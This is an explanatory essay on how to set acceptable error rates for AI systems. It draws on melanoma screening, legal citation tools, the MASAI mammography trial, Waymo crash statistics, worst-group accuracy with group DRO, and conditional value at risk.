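The film system gives a similar result. If a million viewers each see ten recommendations every evening, the system makes 3.65 billion recommendations a year. Suppose a bad recommendation has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm, and the company tolerates one serious harm a year. The tolerable error rate is then 1 / 3.65, or about 27%. Viewers would cancel their subscriptions long before a quarter of the recommendations were bad, so the company's own quality target will be stricter than the safety limit.

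But suppose 10 million of those recommendations go to vulnerable users, such as young children or people recovering from an eating disorder, and each bad one has a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. The tolerable error rate for these recommendations is 1 / (10,000,000 × 0.00001) = 1%. They are only about 0.3% of the total but need a limit 27 times as strict, so the film system shouldn't have a single limit for all users. If the company tolerates one serious harm a year across all its users, it has to divide that allowance between the two groups. An equal split would lower the limits to about 14% for other users and 0.5% for vulnerable users.

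Probability of harm per recommendation may also be the wrong measure. If someone comes to harm after months of similar suggestions, no single suggestion caused it. The company would do better to measure errors per user per year and define an error as a harmful pattern of suggestions.

A fixed limit on the number of harms becomes stricter as a programme grows. If a national programme screened ten times as many people and still accepted only one serious harm a year, its tool could miss at most 0.5% of melanomas. Yet if both programmes missed 5%, a patient would be no worse off in the large one, so a standard meant to protect individuals should state the tolerated harm per 10,000 people. A government may reasonably also want to limit the national total.

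Van Calster and colleagues object to minimum sensitivities in general. They write that requiring at least 90% sensitivity has no basis in decision analysis, though it "seems reasonable at face value". Their reason is that the threshold needed to reach it depends on the prevalence and the specificity. A hypothetical tool C, with 94% sensitivity and 90% specificity, misses one more melanoma than tool A but raises 495 fewer false alarms. It is clearly better at R = 99, but the programme's 95% minimum would rule it out.

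They are right that the minimum can lead to a bad choice. Anyone who insists on tool A is accepting 495 false alarms to find one more melanoma, which makes sense only if R is at least 495. But net benefit can't replace the limit, because it doesn't restrict the total harm. It is sensible to calculate both and investigate when they disagree. Tool C would cause an expected 1.2 serious harms a year instead of 1.0. The one-in-five chance of harm is a guess, so rejecting tool C over that difference would be hard to defend.

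### How safety engineers tie severity to rates

Engineers who design industrial protection systems also work backwards from a tolerated rate of harm. Suppose a chemical reactor would dangerously overheat once every 5 years without protection, and its owner will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. An automatic shutdown can then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this shutdown would need SIL 3.

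| Level | Chance of failing when needed (functions needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions needed more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An emergency shutdown may sit idle for years, so engineers measure how likely it is to fail when needed. A function that operates all the time can fail at any moment, so they count its dangerous failures per hour. The two columns aren't interchangeable. The lesion tool is used on 100 melanomas a year, which makes it a function in frequent use, so the second column applies. It misses five of them a year, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is more than 50 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1. Its 5% miss rate would qualify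 as SIL 1 only under the first column. The levels apply to a complete protective function, so describing a piece of software by itself as "SIL 2" makes little sense.

IEC 61508 also describes a table that combines severity with frequency. An event that would kill several people is unacceptable if it is likely to happen once every 10,000 to 100,000 years. At the same frequency, an event that would cause only minor injuries is tolerable if reducing the risk would cost more than the improvement is worth.

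Aviation has a similar scale. Under the FAA's guidance, a major failure condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people on board, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic one.

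Aviation regulators derived their one-in-a-billion target by dividing up an overall accident rate. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed, as a convenient round number, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. They gave each an equal share, which is one per billion flight hours. The target has served aviation well, but it depends on how often aircraft crashed at the time and how many ways a design can fail.

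Meeting a numerical limit is often not enough. The principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost too much for the good it does. For the more serious risks that IEC 61508 treats as tolerable, the operator may stop only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that tool A meets its 5% limit, but a second photograph of each doubtful mole would find two more melanomas a year for a few thousand pounds. Under ALARP, the clinic should take the second photograph, because the 5% limit is only the highest error rate it may accept. ALARP still requires a cost ratio, since someone has to decide how much preventing a harm is worth.

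### A legal memo and a filed brief

The same arithmetic applies to language models once someone has defined an error, even though they don't sort cases into two classes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the rules on AI in New York's courts and proposes a system for testing legal AI tools. The system must let users set a separate threshold for each task, because the acceptable rate of fabricated citations is different in an exploratory research memo and in a brief filed with a court. Williams gives no figures and leaves the choice of thresholds to others.

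Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law firm's tool writes 6,000 citations a year in briefs. The firm will tolerate one fabricated citation reaching a court every ten years, or 0.1 a year, and its staff catch 95% of fabrications before filing. The tolerable rate of fabrication is then 0.1 / (6,000 × 0.05), or one in 3,000. If the tool also writes 6,000 citations a year in internal memos, and a fabricated one has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching a court, the same tolerance gives a rate of 0.1 / (6,000 × 0.001), or one in 60. The limit for briefs is 50 times as strict, although the tool and the type of error are the same.

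Williams divides the risk of failure into how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it in time. He argues that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often tools fail. The chance of catching an error can matter just as much, and it varies by type of error. A lawyer can look up a citation to check that the case exists, but she would have to repeat the research to discover that a brief omits an important precedent. Omissions therefore need their own limit, and the firm shouldn't assume that the 95% applies to them.

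He also questions whether a rate is always the right standard. A single fabricated citation in a filed brief, he writes, is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents in a large search. He is right about the lawyer's duty, which doesn't allow one fabrication in every 3,000 citations. But no firm can buy a tool assuming it will never fabricate anything, and the firm needs the rate to work out how much checking to do. If the tool fabricates 1% of its citations, the staff must catch more than 99.8% of the fabrications to stay within the firm's tolerance.

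New York's court system has gone further for its own judges and employees. Under its policy, general-purpose AI tools are unsuitable for legal writing and research, so in effect no error rate is low enough to make them acceptable for that work.

### When the inputs are guesses

Both calculations depend on numbers that people may have to guess, but the tolerable miss rate is more sensitive to those guesses. In the first table, Tool A remains the best policy whether R is 60 or 1,600. But the tolerable miss rate rises to 20% if the chance that a missed melanoma ends in serious harm is 5% instead of 20%, and falls to 2% if that chance is 50%. The same tool could therefore be comfortably safe under one estimate and unusable under another.

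In the film example, the guess is even weaker because nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion chance directly. If the true chance were one in ten million, the tolerable error rate would drop from 27% to about 0.3%, and product quality would no longer be the stricter requirement.

Clinicians who reject the calculation and rely on professional judgement still have to make a decision about each patient. Vickers and colleagues point out that a doctor can't use a predicted 40% risk of cancer to decide on a biopsy if nobody can say whether 40% is high or low. And a clinic that buys tool B has acted as if R were below 51, even if no one there has discussed R.

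It is better to publish each guess with a range and check which ones would change the decision. For the lesion tool, doctors could follow up missed melanomas and replace the 20% with a measured figure. Until then, the programme should choose a value near the pessimistic end, because the appointments wasted by too strict a limit are less serious than the deaths that too lax a limit can cause. However, a strict limit also does harm if it keeps a useful tool out of a place with no dermatologists.

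### When people reject a common scale

The cost ratio puts a possible death and a wasted afternoon on the same scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists reject this. On their view the two harms are incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them is correct, so no number of false alarms, whether 51 or 51,000, adds up to a missed melanoma.

If, as this objection holds, no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss, the programme would have to refer everyone, and then it wouldn't need a tool. False alarms also take appointments from other patients, some of whom have cancer. A delay for them is the same kind of harm as a miss, so the comparison is largely between one patient's health and another's.

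Those who accept the objection can still use a weaker rule, which is to set a limit on serious harm and then choose the tool with the fewest false alarms among those that meet it. This avoids stating R, but the limit implies a range for it. A programme that chose tool A over tool C because of the 95% minimum would be treating a miss as at least as bad as 495 false alarms. The objector can rightly reply that choosing between two things doesn't commit anyone to a general exchange rate between them, but then the programme can't explain why the minimum is 95% instead of 94%.

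### When the loss is rare and enormous

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one tool misses 5 melanomas every year, while another misses none for nine years and then misses 50 in the tenth after a faulty software update. Both miss 50 over the decade, so their expected harm is the same, but many people wouldn't consider the tools equal.

The case for judging errors by expected harm is strongest when decisions repeat and each loss is small. Vickers and colleagues imagine someone hurrying home who has records of two bus routes, one averaging 30 minutes and the other 35. She should take the route with the lower average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. If she is wrong, she loses five minutes and can change her mind tomorrow. A health service that makes thousands of decisions can apply the same reasoning to deaths. If it spends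 more to prevent 50 deaths in one accident than to prevent 50 separate deaths, more people will die overall.

This argument is weaker when a loss is irreversible and large enough to affect everything that follows. Fifty misses at once could overwhelm a cancer department and destroy patients' trust in screening, so the harm may be more than ten times that of five misses. A company that goes bankrupt, or a town that permanently loses its drinking water, can't make up the loss in the good years that the average includes. Estimates of the probability of such losses are also less reliable. A clinic will soon notice if its 5% miss rate is really 10%, but an estimate of one in a billion could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone finding out, and testing can rarely confirm or correct it.

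The opposite approach, treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad, also fails. If errors had any chance of causing a catastrophe, the tolerable error rate would be zero. Almost every action carries some such chance, including not using a system that might prevent a disaster, so the rule would forbid almost everything.

A more practical approach is to limit how much damage one failure can do. The programme could install each update at a single clinic for a month before the others get it, and keep enough dermatologists available to take over if the tool has to stop. These steps make the worst outcome less severe, and nobody has to estimate its probability. They work only if someone can detect and reverse a failure before the harm spreads, and where that is impossible, low expected harm is a poor reason to go ahead.

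### Who bears the risk, and who sets R

Both calculations add up harms regardless of who suffers them. That is reasonable for false alarms in the screening programme, because the people who risk them also benefit from the screening. A pedestrian benefits much less from a delivery company's self-driving van. The company and its customers may gain more in total than pedestrians lose, but the pedestrians never agreed to the risk.

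British safety regulators' guidance treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most that a worker should face, but sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk. An AI developer could similarly calculate a separate tolerable error rate for people who gain little from the system, counting only those people as at risk. This would keep their interests from being outweighed by those of many satisfied customers, but it wouldn't show that they would have consented to the lower risk.

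Who should choose R is also a problem, because reasonable people disagree about its value. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed ADNEX with clinicians from different countries, the acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% (R = 19) to 40% (R = 1.5). Patients also differ. Vickers and colleagues contrast a man with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with a patient who dislikes invasive procedures.

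When a decision mainly affects one patient, nobody needs to impose a single R. The software can report a probability, and the patient and doctor can choose the threshold together. This doesn't work for triage, because a patient who insists on a referral at a 0.1% risk takes an appointment that someone at higher risk may need. The health service therefore has to set R for everyone, and it ought to ask patients as well as dermatologists what R should be.

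The developer has the most obvious conflict of interest. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards for the EU's AI Act to concentrate on procedure and leave these value judgements largely to the companies that supply the systems. A company that already knows its test results can choose an R that suits them. Tool B's vendor could plausibly argue for R = 40, and tool A's vendor for R = 60. The buyer can prevent this by publishing R and the tolerated number of serious harms before any vendor submits results. Those numbers may still be wrong, but patients and doctors can challenge them before anyone knows which product would benefit.

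## Comparing the system with people and current practice

People may disagree about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma but still agree that a clinic shouldn't replace its doctors with something worse. Setting a standard by comparing the system with current practice therefore takes fewer guesses than working one out from a tolerable number of harms. But current practice may be poor, and often nobody has measured it.

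### Choosing the baseline

The most useful baseline for a medical AI tool is the care patients would get if the clinic didn't buy it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compare two uses of melanoma software. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it has to do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, it can be less accurate and still help. When AI makes an entirely new procedure possible, there is no baseline, so someone has to estimate the harms directly.

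If doctors will use the tool, the fair comparison is between doctors with it and doctors without it. The tool's score alone isn't enough to predict how well doctors will perform with it, because they may overrule its correct answers or accept its wrong ones.

The result also depends on which doctors the system is compared with, so a vendor can make a tool look better by choosing junior doctors. In a preliminary study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, an AI tool and doctors of varying experience read the same mammograms (breast X-rays). The tool was right in 55% of its disagreements with a consultant and 67% of its disagreements with a junior resident.

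People and software should also be tested on the same cases. A hospital in Copenhagen used an algorithm that had made errors on 13% of knee X-rays in an outside test. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, cite error rates of 10–14% for people who judged knee osteoarthritis, the algorithm's actual task, so it was about as good as they were. It would look at least twice as bad as people if it were compared with the human error rates of 3–6% that the paper cites for X-rays in general.

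Finally, a tool can make fewer errors of one kind than people do but more of another. In the Singapore study, the tool missed fewer cancers than the consultants but raised more false alarms. Suppose general practitioners in the hypothetical screening programme miss 20 of the 100 melanomas and raise 990 false alarms. Tool A misses 15 fewer melanomas but raises 495 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is worse than 33 false alarms. A rule that the tool must beat doctors on both kinds of error would exclude Tool A, even if everyone agreed that a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

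### Non-inferiority

A new method may be worth having even if it is no more accurate, because it is cheaper or saves the time of scarce specialists. Researchers can test such a method in a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial, they fix a margin, which is the most by which the new method may be worse. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The new method passes if

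upper end of the interval for (new error rate / old error rate) < 1 + margin.

A non-inferiority trial sets a stricter standard than finding "no significant difference". A trial with 20 patients would rarely find a significant difference between a good tool and a bad one, so a bad tool could easily pass. In a non-inferiority trial, the same small sample would give a very wide confidence interval, and the tool would fail.

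The margin is a value judgement about how much extra harm to accept in return for the system's other benefits. If dermatologists miss 5 melanomas in 100, a 20% margin allows the system to miss 6. If they miss 30, the same margin allows it to miss 36. A relative margin therefore permits the most additional harm where current practice is worst, so it is sensible to state the margin in patients as well as in per cent.

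Losses can also add up if a clinic compares each new version of its tool only with the one before it. If the clinic replaces the tool four times and each version misses 20% more cases than the last, misses more than double, even though every version was within the margin. The clinic should therefore keep comparing new versions with the original baseline.

### A trial with 105,934 women

MASAI, run in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice.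 In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The margin was 20%.

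| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new procedure narrowly passed because 1.18 is below the limit of 1.20. With a margin of 15%, it would have failed on the same data.

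The trial of AI-supported mammography screening did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with both a 35% fall and an 18% rise, which would be about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Even so, the headline in AusDoc credits AI with a 12% cut, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* makes a similar claim.

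The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier analyses of the trial showed a 29% increase in cancers detected and a 44% reduction in image-reading work. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had roughly the same number of cancers. Most of the 76 would therefore probably have come to light at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light leads to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. This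 suggests that unnecessary diagnoses explain only part of the increase, but confirming it would take longer follow-up.

MASAI is good evidence for one procedure, in which at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram, but it doesn't show that the software could work alone. A hospital would need another trial, with its own margin, before removing the last radiologist.

### Driverless taxis

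Researchers cannot randomly assign road users to encounter human-driven or driverless cars, so they compare crash rates. The best data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage.

Most analyses used to come from the company itself. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent one in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. They therefore read the description of each incident from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes involving all companies' automated cars, they judged that 22% would or might have been reported. Sixty-four of the crashes in that 22% involved Waymo's driverless cars,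 which had travelled about 50 million miles.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people in the same urban areas. That is 68% fewer (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% lower than people's. They had three crashes with cyclists, which is too few for a conclusion. That rate was 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% below to more than three times as high. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively few miles.

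Newer figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The company claims 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than its human baseline. It adjusts that baseline towards the districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 1.5 in Teoh and colleagues' baseline. But Waymo also counts more injury crashes for its own cars, 0.67 per million miles instead of 0.28. The reductions are therefore almost identical, at 82% and 81%, which is reassuring because the two analyses count crashes so differently.

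One criticism is that many of the cars were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of driverless cars from all reporting companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent, and the company points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. It also isn't obvious that researchers should correct for empty cars, because a crash that injures nobody is better than one that injures someone. But some of that benefit disappears if empty taxis add to the traffic.

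These results apply only to Waymo and only to the kinds of roads it used, which excluded motorways. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their rates. There is also no reliable result for deaths yet. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who thinks Waymo will need a billion miles to get one.

### A careful and competent driver

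The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* questions whether beating that average is enough. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter baseline. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

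Comparing the system with a sober, attentive driver is closer to what people expect from a professional, but it is harder to measure. Police record crashes by drunk drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but it has not been able to turn that model into a crash rate on real roads.

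Excluding impaired, distracted and reckless drivers from the human baseline could change how Waymo compares. Suppose, as a rough assumption, that this halved the human crash rate. On the IIHS figures, Waymo's rate would still be about 37% lower overall, but 30% higher in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is also uncertain because the human baseline includes Oakland and other areas where Waymo didn't operate.

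A city might also want to compare driverless taxis with the taxi drivers they would replace. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire vehicles. Andrew Miller, who writes the Changing Lanes newsletter, rejects the claim. Waymo's published mileage includes none in New York, so any such comparison is between driving in different cities. Waymo also notes that no public data on taxi drivers would allow a comparison across a wide range of crashes.

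### Releasing early or waiting

People who accept the average driver as the baseline may still disagree about how much better a car should be before its release. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled this choice in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). According to a summary by Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, releasing cars that are slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

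In a hypothetical country, people who would switch to driverless cars have 200 fatal crashes a year. Today's driverless cars would prevent 10% of them, and those available in five years would prevent 80%. Releasing today's cars now would prevent 20 fatal crashes a year, or 100 by the time the better cars arrive. If the better cars would arrive on the same date either way, waiting for them would lead to 100 more fatal crashes with no offsetting benefit.

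The conclusion depends on that last condition. Early release might bring the better cars sooner, because companies learn from real traffic, but it might also delay them. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and later a car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In the invented country, the better cars save 140 more lives a year than the first ones, so a delay of about nine months would cancel the benefit of early release.

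The case for releasing a self-driving system early is strong when it is clearly better than people, as Waymo's appears to be, and weaker when the advantage is only 10%. Confirming an advantage that small takes an enormous number of miles, and until then the car might be worse than a human driver. A regulator can also allow a limited release, which provides evidence while putting fewer people at risk.

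### How reliable people are in rare emergencies

A human baseline from a benchmark can make people look much less reliable than they are. Benchmark scores reflect average accuracy, but driving and surgery depend on avoiding rare disasters, which people do very well. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. The best programs for recognising handwritten digits, an easy task, make about one mistake in 1,000. By this argument, a system could match people on a benchmark and still be far more dangerous than they are in practice.

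Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a closed track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, which is about 1,000 times the rate of the average human driver. Even so, at 100 decisions per mile, more than 99.99% of its decisions did not lead to a crash, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks.

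However, the one-in-10-billion figure exaggerates the difference, because it counts only human mistakes that kill someone, while the score for digits counts every mistake. By the same method, people have one police-reported crash per 25 million decisions, and they must make many more mistakes that lead to no crash. Brakes, seat belts and the reactions of other drivers prevent most mistakes from becoming deaths. The one-in-10-billion figure is also an average over all drivers, so it doesn't measure how well people drive in the worst conditions.

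Waymo's record since 2022 shows that a complete driverless system can have fewer serious crashes than people. In 2022, companies had worked on driverless cars for more than a decade without deploying them at scale, so it was easy to conclude that software could not match human drivers' reliability. Where the danger lies in rare failures, the human baseline should still be the rate of serious failures in real work, such as injuries per million miles, rather than a test score.

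### Should AI meet a higher bar?

Many people seem to tolerate fewer mistakes from software than from colleagues. Lenskjold and colleagues became interested in this when the knee algorithm misclassified its first patient and they noticed how sceptical they had become. At a morning meeting, they asked the staff of their radiology department what error rate they would accept from people, and then from AI, in reports on knee osteoarthritis. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

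This was an informal phone poll of 44 people, some of them secretaries and administrators, about a condition that is not life-threatening. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap, to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. The poll provides little evidence about the views of patients or about deadly diseases. But the 6.8% limit would have ruled out both the algorithm, which had a 13% error rate, and the people it was meant to help.

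A better reason for a stricter standard is that copies of the same software make the same mistakes. If two dermatologists each miss 5% of melanomas and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same patient's melanoma is only 0.25%. The real chance is higher because some melanomas are hard for everyone to detect. But if two clinics use the same tool, a second opinion may add almost nothing. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in 2026 after some had driven into closed motorway roadworks. An earlier recall concerned cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on while the stop signs were still out. A company can correct a shared fault in every car with one update, which is impossible with human drivers, but officials in Austin reported more incidents with school buses after the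 update.

Software also makes mistakes that people would not. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* tested an AI tool on a mock version of a British specialist examination. The tool was wrong on 14 of the 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists read correctly. In one case it classed a pelvis with Paget's disease as normal. Its developers had not trained it to recognise this bone disorder. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* studied children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 cases, and the radiologists were right in 76.

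If such a tool replaces a doctor, it will harm some patients whom almost any doctor would have diagnosed correctly, even if it makes fewer errors overall. If it is used alongside a doctor, the difference can help, because each may detect what the other misses. How often doctors catch the tool's errors is a separate question.

Accountability is a weaker reason to require a lower error rate. A dermatologist can explain her decision to a patient and may lose her licence if she was negligent. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention the difficulty of contesting an AI system's decisions as a possible reason to demand better performance. But halving errors doesn't help the remaining victims get an explanation or compensation. A law or contract that makes someone responsible for the system's errors would address this more directly.

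A higher standard also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Suppose that the clinic could replace general practitioners who miss 20 melanomas a year with tool A, which misses 5, but decides to wait three years for a tool that misses 2. The delay means 45 more missed melanomas but 1,485 fewer false alarms than using tool A straight away. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road-safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, he similarly complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

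A general rule that AI must make half as many errors as people is therefore hard to defend. It would delay useful systems without preventing shared faults or making anyone accountable. A better rule would require total harm to be no higher than under current practice, allowing for measurement uncertainty, and add a requirement for each specific danger. For example, the clinic could separately limit how often the tool misses melanomas that nearly every dermatologist would recognise, and send patients who want a second opinion to someone who doesn't use the tool.

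## Setting a worst-case requirement

Even if a clinic limits a tool's total harm to the level of current practice, it must still decide how badly the tool may perform in the worst case. The worst case can be the worst-served group, the worst few per cent of outcomes or the worst permitted input. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another, so if a standard requires only good "worst-case performance", the vendor can choose whichever definition is easiest to meet.

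### The worst group

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever listed group has the lowest. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, define it as a minimum over all groups *g*, which in words is

worst-group accuracy = min over *g* of P(the system's answer is right, given that the case belongs to *g*).

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, and each group can be defined by the right answer and one other attribute, such as skin tone. Suppose a lesion tool finds 96% of melanomas in light skin and 76% in dark skin, and correctly clears 85% of harmless moles in light skin and 88% in dark skin. Its worst-group accuracy is 76%. If the developer raises that 76% to 90%, the worst group becomes harmless moles in light skin, at 85%, so the figure now measures false alarms instead of missed melanomas. A clinic that cares more about misses should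 instead use the lowest sensitivity (the share of melanomas found) across skin tones.

A worst-group limit also protects the clinic if its mix of patients changes. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of patients, so it can't fall below the lowest of them whatever the mix. This protection holds only while accuracy within each group stays the same, and it doesn't cover groups missing from the list, such as patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain.

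Ordinary training minimises the average loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) instead trained networks to minimise the average loss in the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The algorithm raises the weight of groups with large losses, so the network learns more from them. One test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. A network trained the ordinary way was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate in the worst group.

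The new objective was often not enough by itself. In a second test, on hair colour in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either method. The networks had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, including those in the small groups, so there was hardly any training loss left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues also stopped training early, before the network could memorise the rare examples, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% for birds and 88.3% for hair colour.

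"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" reports that group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but that is relative to ordinary training that also stopped early. Most developers would have used a fully trained ordinary network, and compared with that, average accuracy fell by 4.1 points for birds and 3.0 for hair colour. These losses are still modest next to the gains of 26 and 47 points in the worst group.

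### Two images per group

Even the smallest groups in Sagawa and colleagues' data had dozens or hundreds of training examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tried group DRO and four other correction methods with far fewer examples. In most of their data sets, each minority group had eight images for training and two for validation, which developers use to choose between versions of a model.

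One data set contained tissue samples from two hospitals whose images had different tints. Nearly all the healthy samples came from one hospital and nearly all the cancerous ones from the other. A network with no correction apparently learned to tell the hospitals apart. It scored 99.0% on the validation images but 9.2% in the worst group of a large, balanced test set.

Splitting the validation score by group would have revealed the problem here, because accuracy in the worst group was 0%. But a group of two images can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too crude for choosing between corrected versions. In a hair-colour test, choosing by validation score would have meant picking a version that did worse on the test set than another candidate. In a task on smiling faces, group DRO with correct group labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. With labels from an automatic tool,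 which were right for only a fifth of the images it placed in one minority group, worst-group accuracy rose to 40.8%. Inaccurate labels are unlikely to be better than correct ones, and Delzer and Bender blame the tiny validation groups for this kind of result.

They applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, which probably made it less effective, so their results don't refute the earlier ones. But a developer who has two examples from a group can't credibly promise a specific accuracy for that group. The clinic should ask for more cases or exclude the group from the tool's domain until it has them.

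### The worst few per cent of outcomes

A group limit still uses an average within each group, which can hide a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses CVaR for AI agents, with α set to 20%, and credits the measure to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000).

Suppose a clinic measures each day's loss as the number of false alarms that would do equal harm. With system X, 95 days in 100 have no loss, four have a loss of 10, and one has a loss of 1,000, perhaps because a faulty update makes the system label every melanoma that day as harmless. With system Y, every day has a loss of 12.

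| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | (4 × 10 + 1,000) / 100 = 10.4 | 12 |
| Average of the worst 5% of days | (4 × 10 + 1,000) / 5 = 208 | 12 |
| Worst day | 1,000 | 12 |

X is slightly better on average but far worse in the tail. CVaR is the ordinary average at α = 100%, and a smaller α gives the tail more weight. For X, CVaR is 52 at α = 20% and 1,000 at α = 1%. Y has the lower CVaR at any α below about 87%, so the clinic doesn't need to agree on an exact value here.

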